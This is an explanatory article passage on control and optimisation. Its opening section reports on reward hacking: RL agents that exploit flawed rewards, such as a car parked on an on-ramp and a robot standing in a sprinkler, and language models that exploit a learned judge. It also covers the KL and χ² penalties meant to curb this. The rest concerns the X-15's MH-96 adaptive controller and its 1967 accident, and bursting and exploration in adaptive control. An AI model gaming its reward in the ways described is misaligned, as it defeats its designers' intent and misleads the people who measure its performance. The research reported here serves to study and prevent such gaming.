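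They tested the idea on four control tasks, each with a plausible but flawed reward. In a traffic simulation, the agent controls a few cars on a road with an on-ramp, and its reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Without a penalty, it parks a car on the ramp, so traffic on the main road flows freely while the cars behind the parked one wait forever. In a pandemic simulation, the reward leaves out the political downsides of restrictions. An insulin controller is rewarded for spending less on insulin, and a tomato-watering robot can gain reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), at the best penalty weight for each method.

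| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
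| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the insulin task, nearly all the improvement comes from comparing states rather than actions, and the penalty's choice of divergence hardly matters. A controller that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. In the tomato task, the choice of χ² matters more.

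The comparison makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the weights using the true reward, which a designer doesn't have. The choice of weight can be critical. In the traffic task, setting the weight of the χ² penalty on states and actions to a quarter of its best value gave −54.35, almost as bad as using no penalty.

The penalty is also harder to compute than one on actions. It requires training a second network, a discriminator, to estimate how much more often the agent visits a state than the reference does. The published code caps the penalty on each step to keep training stable, so a large enough reward error could still outweigh it.

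Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained this way still visited states that the reference never visits. They traced this to the discriminator, which received too few updates to recognise such states, and more training reduced the visits. Their own method maximises the true reward in the worst case consistent with r. In the example with r = 0.8, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.125 to 0.14. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator flagged no states unvisited by the reference for any policy, possibly only because it missed rare ones. Liu and colleagues leave this as an open problem, which is serious because the penalty is meant to catch rare departures.

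### Weak penalties and none

Many developers now train language models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and some have dropped the KL penalty for these tasks. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so it can't have a heavy tail. A KL divergence of 0.04 can raise the average of such a reward by at most about 0.14, because Pinsker's inequality says a probability can change by at most √(KL/2). An accurate checker also leaves few errors to exploit.

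*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical value of β for this kind of training and treats β = 1 as a stress test. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that three popular training libraries still offer the KL penalty, but a fourth, Prime-RL, seems to have removed it. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model without the penalty. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 41.5 to 54.0 per cent, and the difference from training with the penalty was relatively small.

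Besides limiting the effect of reward errors, the penalty is meant to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β = 0, the objective no longer refers to the original model, so nothing in it discourages forgetting. *APO* (2025) observed this forgetting in a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster at first, but its reasoning later got worse, and it did worse on general tests throughout.

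A weak penalty may not keep training stable either. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), the reward of a model trained on a number puzzle with β = 0.001 crashed to zero after about 900 steps. The paper's explanation is that the penalty limits the average departure from the reference but not the rare updates that change the policy drastically, which resembles the heavy-tail argument. The researchers tried only this value and note that a larger one might have prevented the collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty, which they can raise without getting better at the task. A penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the resulting collapse.

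Removing the KL penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a learned judge, but keeping it may not help much. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model using rewards from a judge that scores responses without reasoning first. A stronger judge's scores showed that the model exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every penalty weight β from 0 to 0.1. The paper notes that this agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found that adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve scores from a stronger judge.

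Some developers move the reference instead of changing β. Each time they replace it with the current policy, the optimal policy gains another factor of exp(score/β), so ten rounds of training have the same target as one round with the original reference and β/10. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting the reference still worked better than reducing β on the equivalent schedule. According to the paper, this is because each reset keeps the policy near responses where the reward model has already proved reliable. But the penalty then limits only the change since the last reset, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing.

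## The X-15 flight controller that raised its gain to the edge of stability

The penalties in the last two sections restrain a policy whose model or reward is wrong. A controller with an accurate model can still fail if its corrections arrive late. In the heated room of the first section, a gain of 1 would remove the whole error in one step. Now suppose that each temperature reading reaches the controller a step late, so that it corrects the previous error instead of the current one:

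next error = error − k × previous error.

The table shows what happens from a start of two errors of 1.

| Gain k | Errors | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19, 0.11 | Fades without changing sign |
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 | Fading oscillation |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 | Repeats every six steps |
| 1.2 | 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91 | Growing oscillation |

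At k = 1, the error reaches zero on the third step, but the controller is still responding to the previous error of 1, so it pushes the error to −1. It then overshoots the same way in the other direction.

To find where the behaviour changes, suppose that each error is z times the one before. The rule then becomes z² = z − k, which gives

z = ½ (1 ± √(1 − 4k)).

For positive k up to 0.25, both solutions lie between 0 and 1, so the error dies away without oscillating. Above 0.25, the square root is of a negative number, so the error oscillates, and the size of the oscillation changes by a factor of √k at each step. The oscillation fades if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The error settles fastest at k = 0.25, and any stronger correction makes it settle more slowly.

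Without the delay, the error grows only when k exceeds 2. A delay of one step lowers this limit to 1, two steps to 0.62, and ten steps to 0.15. The earlier regulator that guarded against the worst disturbances had a gain of exactly 1, so a one-step delay that its designer had overlooked would make it oscillate forever.

In a real machine the swings can't keep growing, because an *actuator*, the device that carries out the controller's commands, can move only so far and so fast. Reaching either limit is called *saturation*. Suppose the room's heating and cooling can change the temperature by at most 1 degree per step, and k is 2. From an error of 0.1, the swings grow for a few steps and then settle into the repeating pattern 1.3, 0.7, −0.3, −1.3, −0.7, 0.3. This is a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size.

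A limit on speed also adds delay. The X-15's tail surfaces could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second. If the controller commanded a swing of 15 degrees each way once a second, the surface would move only 6.5 degrees each way and would reach each turning point about 0.18 seconds late. Larger commands increase the lag, up to a quarter of a cycle. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, write that such limits are particularly harmful when a system has to act quickly, and warn that they can make it unstable.

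### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and it reached altitudes of up to 354,200 feet and speeds above six times the speed of sound. The pressure of the airflow on its tail ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A tail movement that hardly affected the aircraft at the top of its flight could turn it violently at lower altitudes. In the room example's terms, k is the controller's gain multiplied by the effect of the tail, so k would vary enormously during each flight if the gain were fixed.

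Two of the three X-15s had a conventional system whose gains the pilot selected. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. Moving the stick set a desired rate of rotation, which the system smoothed over about half a second in pitch (nose up or down) and a third of a second in roll. The system then multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by the gain and moved the tail accordingly.

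A separate circuit, the gain changer, adjusted the gain. It filtered the signal that drove the tail to keep only oscillations near the control loop's natural frequency, then compared their size with a preset level. It raised the gain when the oscillations were smaller than this level and lowered it when they were larger. The gain therefore rose to what NASA calls the *critical gain*, where the loop is on the verge of instability, and the gain changer then kept the oscillation small and steady. In the room example, this would mean raising k to about 1 and keeping it there.

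Engineers usually leave a *gain margin*, often a factor of two, between the gain they use and the critical gain, at which the system becomes unstable. Thompson and Welsh (1970), in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, state that the MH-96's designers wanted this margin to be nearly zero, so that the gain would always be as high as possible. Keeping the gain near the critical value also made the aircraft respond the same way throughout the flight. If thicker air doubled the effect of the tail, the critical gain halved, and the gain changer lowered the gain to match without measuring the air.

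### Sixty-five flights

The MH-96 flew 65 times, beginning in December 1961. NASA found that it gave the aircraft a nearly constant response at almost all flight conditions where the tail was effective, and that its designers hadn't needed accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In one trial, engineers coated one side of the horizontal tail with heat-resistant material, making it an inch thicker than the other, and the aircraft handled the same. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the handling acceptable even when engineers changed the aircraft's stability so much that nobody could have flown it unaided.

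The MH-96 was also reliable. It had duplicate channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other raised that channel's gain to compensate. Only two lasting failures affected the system's performance during the 65 flights, and the pilot noticed only one of them.

The MH-96 helped most during the return from high altitude, when its high gain damped the aircraft's swings while the air was still thin. The fixed-gain aircraft often entered thicker air still swinging. Its pilot then had trouble stopping the oscillation by hand, because the frequency was changing quickly and a badly timed correction could make the swings worse. The MH-96 also switched automatically between the tail and the small rockets that turned the aircraft above the atmosphere. One X-15 pilot wrote that the system left time for checking instruments and "sightseeing".

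In most other phases of flight, pilots gave the two systems similar ratings, according to NASA because both damped oscillations well enough. Engineers measure damping with the *damping ratio*, which is 0 for an oscillation that never fades and 1 for the lowest damping that prevents oscillation. The MH-96's target was 0.5, while the fixed-gain system's ratio varied but stayed above 0.3 at reasonable air pressures. Each swing is about 14 per cent as large as the previous one in the same direction at 0.3, and about 3 per cent at 0.5, and the pilots considered the oscillation effectively damped out in both cases.

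### When the gain changer misjudged the gain

NASA also found that the gain usually wasn't close to its critical value. Turbulence, vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some oscillation at the frequency the gain changer measured, so they made it lower the gain unnecessarily. Pilots usually noticed no difference, but on one flight electrical noise made the system perform so badly that the pilot switched to controlling the small rockets by hand.

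The gain could also rise too high, which was more dangerous. In thin air the tail had little effect, so the loop didn't oscillate and the gain went to its maximum. It should have fallen as the aircraft descended, but the mechanical linkages had slack in them. Small movements of the servos, the motors that carried out the controller's commands, didn't reach the tail, so the gain changer had no oscillation to detect. When a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, the gain was already above its critical value, and the tail began to shake. During ground tests the shaking also moved the pilot's controls. Engineers slowed the servos to roughly the tail's maximum of 26 degrees per second and made the gain changer reduce the gain faster, which essentially stopped the controls from shaking.

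Saturation could hide the oscillation too. Suppose an amplifier can't put out more than 10 volts, and its input is a steady 15 volts with a ripple of 2 volts either way. Its output is a constant 10 volts, with no ripple. On the X-15, a large, slow command could remove the warning signal in this way, and the gain changer would then raise the gain because it detected no oscillation. The next section explains how a lack of variation can mislead other adaptive controllers.

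This contributed to a brief loss of roll control on two flights. In the one NASA describes in detail, the pilot commanded a modest amount of pitch along with some roll. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, so even small commands could saturate the electronics. The pitch servo reached its maximum speed and began to lag, and the aircraft became unstable in roll. The X-15 was especially vulnerable because it used the same two surfaces for both motions, moving them together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. Pitch control could therefore use all the available movement and leave none for roll.

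Vibration in the tail also caused difficulty. Shortly before the MH-96's first flight, the fixed-gain system on another X-15 made the horizontal tail resonate. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so engineers gave it a deep *notch filter*, which blocks signals around the vibration's frequency. The filter also delayed signals at other frequencies, and this lag produced limit cycles. The engineers compromised between blocking the vibration and limiting the delay, but the result was acceptable only after they reduced the controller's maximum and minimum gains.

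Limit cycles still occurred in flight. A pilot's notes on the first MH-96 flight, reproduced by Aviations Militaires, describe one in yaw (the nose swinging left and right) at about ten cycles per second. It shook the structure and the controls until the pilot selected a fixed gain.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams piloted the X-15-3 on its 65th flight, a climb to about 250,000 feet with several experiments on board. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

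The B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began arcing. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for 2 minutes and 46 seconds. According to Thompson and Welsh, the electrical noise repeatedly drove the MH-96's gains below their critical values and slowed their recovery. Adams reported that warning lights for the flight computer and instruments had come on.

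At 10:31:40, Adams began a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre. The aircraft rolled further than intended and began to yaw slowly to the right. Half a minute after the manoeuvre ended, he reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress swings. Ground control acknowledged this but told him his heading was good.

The aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, according to NASA, with its nose about 15 degrees to the right of its direction of travel. At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets with the left-hand stick. He had earlier switched his main attitude instrument to the less common of its two modes. Barshi and colleagues find that he now responded as though it were in the usual mode, and he didn't correct the yaw error.

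He reported at 10:33:39 that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5. The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30 after three turns. It was then upside down at about 118,000 feet, diving at 45 degrees and Mach 4.7.

Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle. The tail surfaces swung back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. NASA's 1971 report attributes the loss of control to saturation, as on the two earlier flights. Meanwhile the aircraft was falling rapidly into thicker air. Air density increases more than twelvefold between 118,000 feet and about 65,000 feet, where the aircraft broke up, so a gain that was safe at the start of the dive could have been far too high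 by the end. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, 17 seconds after the limit cycle started, and Adams was killed.

### Disagreement over the cause

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, emphasize the design of the adaptive controller, which had no mathematical proof of stability. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of the flight and entered a spin, with the gains in a limit cycle.

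They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller. Its designers calculated a baseline set of gains for ten points along the planned flight, and an adaptive part adds corrections. When a surface reaches the limit of its travel, the controller estimates how much of the tracking error results from that limit and adapts only to the rest. This addresses one of the main faults of the MH-96, which could raise its gain because of saturation. The replacement completed the flight with the same loss of effectiveness. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

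Their simulation does not support a conclusion that strong. It tests one kind of failure on one planned path, whereas the real disturbance was intermittent electrical noise that affected the instruments as well as the controls. The model also leaves out Adams's misreading of his display, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, although the real one did. The paper says how far the tail surfaces could turn but gives no limit on how fast, even though the real surfaces were moving at their maximum speed in the final limit cycle. Its reconstruction of the gain changer is designed to detect oscillations at about half a cycle per second, far slower than the oscillations of ten cycles per second in the notes on the first flight, though those were in yaw.

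Dydek and colleagues also worked mainly from radio transcripts, because they believed no flight data from the crash were available. But Thompson and Welsh had published a record in 1970 of the aircraft's altitude, attitude, servo position and pitch gain.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) developed the argument further, again with a replacement controller that accounts for limits on how far the control surfaces can move. The IEEE Control Systems Society gave the article its magazine's outstanding paper award in 2011. The idea that a poor adaptive controller caused the crash has also spread beyond engineering journals. A photograph caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* presents it as the finding of a NASA report. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) presents an adaptive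 controller that is guaranteed to be stable when the actuators have a hard limit on their speed.

NASA re-examined the accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). Orr and Dennehy then analyzed the limit cycle in a 2017 article in the *Journal of Aircraft*. They found that the fault lay in the filters meant to keep the controller from exciting structural vibrations, rather than in the adaptation. The filters' design had ignored the limits on the actuators' speed.

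Before the first flight, engineers had seen the notch filter's lag produce limit cycles, which fits this explanation. A control surface that has reached its maximum speed also adds lag. Tests that use only small movements don't reveal this added lag, so the gain that looks critical in those tests will be too high for large movements. If Orr and Dennehy are right, a controller with the same filters and an equally high fixed gain could have failed in the same way.

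Orr and Dennehy's finding rules out a fault in the adaptation, but not in the rest of the controller. Barshi and colleagues, who include Orr, conclude that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain as a contributing factor. The disagreement is about which part of the controller was at fault. The remedy would be a better rule for adjusting the gain if Dydek and colleagues are right, or filters designed for the actuators' real limits if Orr and Dennehy are. Orr and Dennehy's explanation has better support, because it accounts for the actuators' speed limit and they had reconstructed flight data to work from.

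In *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025) trace the X-15's control problems to the shape of the aircraft. They reconstructed a flight in April 1962 on which Neil Armstrong, returning from high altitude in the X-15-3, skipped off the atmosphere and flew far off course. Natural damping weakens as speed rises, and at high speed the X-15 had so little that its controller needed very high gains to compensate. They estimate that the yaw gain was at its maximum for the whole flight but still too low for good damping. Test data show that the roll controller was in a limit cycle 30 seconds before the skip. Engineers later removed part of the lower tail fin, which made the aircraft easier to control.

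None of these explanations covers the whole accident, because the aircraft was already in serious trouble before the limit cycle began. Barshi and colleagues argue that the untested experiment in the wingtip started the sequence of events, and that the flight could very likely have ended safely if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. They also believe the limit cycle probably wouldn't have happened if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

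### What the extra gain was worth

The accident record alone doesn't show that the MH-96 was more dangerous than a fixed gain. The X-15 programme had one fatal accident in 199 flights. If the accident had been equally likely on every flight, the chance of it happening on one of the MH-96's 65 flights would have been about one in three. The X-15-3 also flew many of the high-altitude missions, where recovery was hardest regardless of the controller.

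Ordinary flights provide more useful evidence on whether it made sense to use the highest gain possible. High gain clearly helped in thin air, where a fixed gain low enough for dense air would have been weak. This is a reason to change the gain during the flight, but not to keep it at the edge of stability. The gain was often well below critical, and pilots rarely noticed. Thompson and Welsh concluded that the adaptive systems they had tested offered no substantial improvement in handling, even on an aircraft with the X-15's range of speeds and altitudes.

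The MH-96's designers treated the highest stable gain as a measure of performance, but beyond a certain point, raising the gain stopped improving what the pilots cared about and kept reducing the margin for unexpected delays. In the room example, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 lets the actuator's effect double before the oscillation stops fading. It also makes the error settle faster, so when there is a delay, the lower gain is better even if nothing goes wrong.

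A stability margin wouldn't have prevented the electrical fault, the misread instrument or the spin. It might have kept the tail under control during the dive, but Adams might still not have had enough altitude and control to pull out.

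## Adaptive controllers that stop gathering information

When saturation hid the oscillation in the X-15's tail signal, the gain changer could not detect it and raised the gain. Many other adaptive controllers also learn from the signals they are designed to suppress. They estimate how the system behaves from its recent movements, then take the action that would be best if the estimate were correct. This extends the ordinary regulator's *certainty equivalence* to an unknown system. Although the regulator can ignore noise without performing worse, treating a wrong estimate as true usually does worsen a controller's performance.

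Estimating a system's parameters requires *excitation*, which is enough variation in the system's signals to reveal them, but good control tends to remove this variation. A heater that holds a room at exactly 20 degrees produces the same reading all night, and that reading fits many combinations of heater power and insulation. Excitation is *persistent* if every time window of some fixed length contains at least a set amount of variation in every direction, meaning every combination of the unknown parameters.

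### On target with a wrong estimate

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces the problem to a system with one unknown number. The output y follows

next y = θy + a + u,

where θ is 1.5, u is the action and a is a constant push that the controller's model leaves out. The controller has an estimate θ̂ and sets u to the target minus θ̂y. After each step it adjusts the estimate by

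γy × (prediction error) / (α + y²),

with γ and α both equal to 0.1.

If the target is 1 and the push is 0.9, the output settles exactly on target while the estimate settles at 2.4. At an output of 1, a multiplier of 2.4 gives the same result as a multiplier of 1.5 plus a push of 0.9, so the controller's predictions are correct, but its corrections are far too strong. If something disturbs the output, the deviation changes sign at every step and takes two steps to shrink by about 10 per cent. With a push above about 0.95, the output can't stay at the target.

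If the target is 0, the estimate cannot settle at any value. Suppose the push is 0.1 and the estimate starts at the correct value of 1.5. The output is then 0.1, and the controller attributes this error to the multiplier and raises its estimate. This brings the output closer to the target even though the estimate is now less accurate. After about 240 steps, the output has fallen to 0.05 and the estimate has reached 2.5. Beyond that point, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove, and the output begins to oscillate.

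These swings supply the missing information. Once the output is large, the push is negligible by comparison, and the estimate moves back towards 1.5. As the swings die away, the signals become quiet and the estimate can start to drift again. Engineers call the slow movement *parameter drift* and the sudden oscillation *bursting*.

### What causes the bursts

Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) gave the first full account. It showed bursts in several widely used algorithms and recommended input signals with many frequencies. The conference paper *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (December 1984) had already found that excitation plays a major role when disturbances combine with behaviour the model omits. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) linked slow drift to small unmodelled lags and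 noted that feedback with fixed parameters does not have this instability.

Espana and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, credit Anderson with the discovery but dispute the explanation. They studied essentially the same loop as Åström's, in which any constant target other than zero counts as persistent excitation. Bursts could still occur, because the target also has to be large relative to the push. When the push is small, they found three cases:

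- If the target is larger than the push, the output reaches the target and stays there.
- If the target is smaller and has the same sign, any bursts probably give way to a steady alternation between two values.
- If the target is zero, or smaller than the push and opposite in sign, bursts can continue indefinitely, and from some starting points the estimate grows without limit.

A regulator's target and push are both normally close to zero, so a tiny change in either can move the regulator from one case to another.

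*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) attributes bursting to the goal of the estimation. Its argument covers any algorithm that finds the right parameters when the data are informative and free of disturbances. Suppose the output is the input times an unknown number whose true value is 1. If the input varies between −0.01 and 0.01, a disturbance of three times the input, never larger than 0.03, produces the same data as if the number were 4. The algorithm therefore converges to 4, and when the input later rises to 1, its prediction is wrong by 3.

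Shrinking the disturbance doesn't make the burst smaller if the input shrinks with it. With a tenth of each, the algorithm still converges to 4, although it may take longer. The small input in this construction is persistently exciting, which supports Espana and Praly's view that excitation has to be judged relative to the disturbance. But the disturbance is also unlikely, since it has to follow the input closely for a long time, and the proof doesn't show how often this would happen.

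Åström adds a cause that does not require drift. Adaptation passes sensor noise into the controller's parameters, so the strength of the feedback fluctuates randomly. In the simplest model, a deviation x decays at an average rate of 1, but the rate is noisy with intensity r. The probability that x exceeds a large value t falls as t^−(1 + 2/r). At r = 1 this is t^−3, the same heavy tail as the reward errors discussed earlier, and the variance is infinite for r ≥ 2. The loop can therefore produce occasional large bursts even though its average behaviour is stable. Slower adaptation lets less noise through but makes the controller slower to respond to real changes.

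### A gain that leaks away

A controller that only adjusts its gain, without estimating anything, can go through a similar cycle. Suppose an error x grows at rate 1 − k, where k is the gain, and k grows at rate γx². The gain rises until the error shrinks, then stops. But if noise keeps the mean square error at 0.01 and γ is 1, the gain rises by 1 every 100 time units and never comes down. In a system with any delay, it eventually becomes high enough to cause oscillation. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes the same risk in neural network controllers, whose weights may drift to very large values without persistent excitation.

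Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic proposed a *leak* that pulls the parameters back towards zero. The gain then changes at the rate

γx² − σk.

With σ = 0.01 and almost no error, k falls from 3 as 3e^(−0.01t). It reaches 1 after about 110 time units, and the error begins to grow again. If nothing disturbs the system, the error is by then so small that it needs another 170 time units to return to its starting size, by which time k has fallen to about 0.18. The error then rises quickly to about 0.8 and drives k up to about 1.8, which ends the burst, and k starts to leak again.

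Without disturbances, these bursts fade. The quantity

(1 − k)² + γx² − σ ln(γx²)

falls at the rate 2σ(1 − k)², so it keeps decreasing until k = 1 and x² = σ/γ. The second burst reaches about 0.5 and the third about 0.4, and the error finally settles at 0.1. Near the end, the swings are about 44 time units apart and each is about 20 per cent smaller than the last. With so little damping, random disturbances can keep the oscillation going.

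The leak also makes the error settle permanently at 0.1 instead of zero. If the error grew at rate b − k, where the designer doesn't know b, it would settle at √(σb/γ). *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2023) identifies the main disadvantage of leakage as an error that remains even without disturbances and whose size nobody can calculate in advance.

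One variant, *e-modification*, makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so in the example k would stay at 3 while the error was zero. E-modification may perform poorly when disturbances are large and oscillating, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*.

Another option is to pull the estimates towards a sensible guess instead of zero. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2023) studies estimators that fit a model to a sliding window of recent data. These estimators usually penalise departures from their earlier estimate, so the estimate can drift a little at a time even when the noise is small. The paper replaces the earlier estimate with a fixed guess. It proves that errors in the estimated state then stay in proportion to the noise, apart from a bias that a longer window reduces, although the parameter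 estimates may still be wrong.

### Caution can switch the controller off

If acting on a wrong estimate is dangerous, a natural response is to act less when the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the next state is 1.2x + bu plus noise with a variance of 1. The controller's estimate of the control effect b is 1, with variance P. The expected square of the next state, leaving out the noise, is

(1.2x + u)² + Pu²,

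which is smallest at u = −1.2x/(1 + P). If b really is 1, the state grows whenever P is above 5. At P = 9 it grows by 8 per cent a step.

The action also determines how much the controller learns. Each step adds u² to 1/P, so a weak action leaves P high. The table compares four actions at x = 1 and P = 9.

| Controller | Action | Next state if b = 1 | Expected square of next state | P afterwards |
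|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 9 |
| Cautious | −0.12 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 7.97 |
| Optimistic, assumes b = 4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 4.97 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −1.2 | 0 | 12.96 | 0.64 |

The cautious action is the best for a single step, but only 10 per cent better than doing nothing. At x = 0.1, it would reduce P only from 9 to 8.99. Control engineers call this failure to gather information the *turn-off* effect. A planner that heavily penalizes uncertainty avoids new information for much the same reason.

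In this system the turn-off is temporary, because the growing state leads to larger actions, which reveal b. But it can be permanent if the estimate of b is zero. Doing nothing is then the best action for a single step, however large x is, so the controller learns nothing about b and the state grows by 20 per cent a step.

According to Annaswamy and Fradkov's *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), Alexander Feldbaum argued in 1960 that an optimal action for an uncertain system has a *dual* role. It has to probe the system to improve the estimates while being cautious enough to keep control, and these aims conflict. A dual controller would choose each action by considering its effect on later estimates as well as on the next state. The exact calculation is rarely possible, and Annaswamy and Fradkov call finding the right mix of probing and caution a huge challenge.

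A simpler substitute is an optimistic controller, which plans for the most favourable system consistent with its data. When effort is penalised, that is a system where control has a strong effect, such as b = 4, one standard deviation above the estimate. The resulting action adds about six times as much information as the cautious one. But if b is actually −2, the action pushes the state the wrong way, from 1 to 1.8.

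### Ignoring small errors and limiting the estimates

Most of the older remedies stop the estimates from moving when the data are poor, but add no information. A *dead zone* switches off adaptation while the error is small. In Åström's loop with a target of 0 and a push of 0.1, a dead zone of 0.1 would freeze the estimate at its correct starting value. Espana and Praly show that the dead zone must be at least as wide as the sum of the target and the push to guarantee that the estimate never drifts from the stable range into the unstable one. The designer therefore has to know how large the disturbance can be and accept errors up to the width of the dead zone.

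These errors can be large. Tsakalis simulated a controller that alternated between 85 time units with a small, varying target and 15 with a constant target of 1. During the first phase, a disturbance of at most 0.5 pushed the estimates towards values that would make the loop unstable. Without a dead zone, the output burst whenever the target rose to 1. A dead zone of 0.6 greatly reduced the bursts, but the peak error in the second phase was close to 2, twice the target. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) warns that a dead zone may also halt adaptation too early, and proposes using measured performance to decide when to stop adapting.

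Karafyllis and Krstic use a dead zone in a controller that estimates no parameters. Its gain rises whenever a measure of the state's size exceeds a limit chosen by the designer, and otherwise stays constant. They prove that this measure eventually falls to the limit and that the gain stops growing, even without a known bound on the disturbance or the parameters. The proof requires that the action can directly counter every disturbance. It gives no useful upper bound on the gain in advance, so the gain could still grow large enough for an overlooked delay to make the system unstable.

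*Projection* confines the estimates to a range that the designer believes contains the true values. This limits the size of bursts but does not prevent them. In Tsakalis's analysis, the worst burst is roughly the largest input times the distance from the true values to the furthest point in the range. A narrower range is therefore safer, as long as it contains the true values.

Tsakalis also tested a projection range that shrinks as data rule out possible parameter values. After an initial burst, the estimates could no longer drift far towards instability, and the error in the second phase went to zero. This method needs a reliable bound on the disturbance at every moment. If the bound is wrong, the data can rule out every value and force a restart. The method also assumes the system doesn't change. If the true parameters drift during a quiet period, neither this method nor a dead zone can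 detect the drift, and the error appears only when the signals become large again.

### How much testing is enough

A *test signal*, usually a small random addition to the action, directly addresses the lack of information, but it also disturbs the system the controller is trying to hold steady.

Ordinary noise can't always replace a test signal. Suppose the next state is ax + bu plus noise, and the controller always sets u = −kx. The data then determine only a − bk. With k = 1, a system with a = 1.2 and b = 1 looks the same as one with a = 2.2 and b = 2, since both multiply the state by 0.2. Adding a small test signal to u separates them because it varies the action independently of the state.

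A rough calculation shows how strong the signal should be in linear-quadratic control, the regulator problem from earlier but with an unknown system. If the test signal has variance v, it costs about v per step. After T steps, the squared error of the estimates is about 1/(vT). The extra cost of acting on them is proportional to the squared error, because the cost curve is flat near the best gain. Leaving out constants and the larger errors at the start, the total extra cost is

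vT + T × 1/(vT) = vT + 1/v.

The total extra cost is lowest at v = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. For 10,000 steps, the best variance is 0.01 and the total extra cost is 200. The total would rise to about 10,000 with a variance of 1, because of the testing, or with a variance of 0.0001, because of poor estimates.

Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved in 2020 that no method for this class of problem can, in general, make regret grow more slowly than √T. They also proved that certainty equivalence achieves this rate with just the addition of a fading random test signal, if the designer starts with a controller that keeps the system stable. Optimistic methods had reached the same rate in 2011, but they require a harder calculation at each update. At this rate, the average loss from exploring falls towards zero, although the total keeps growing.

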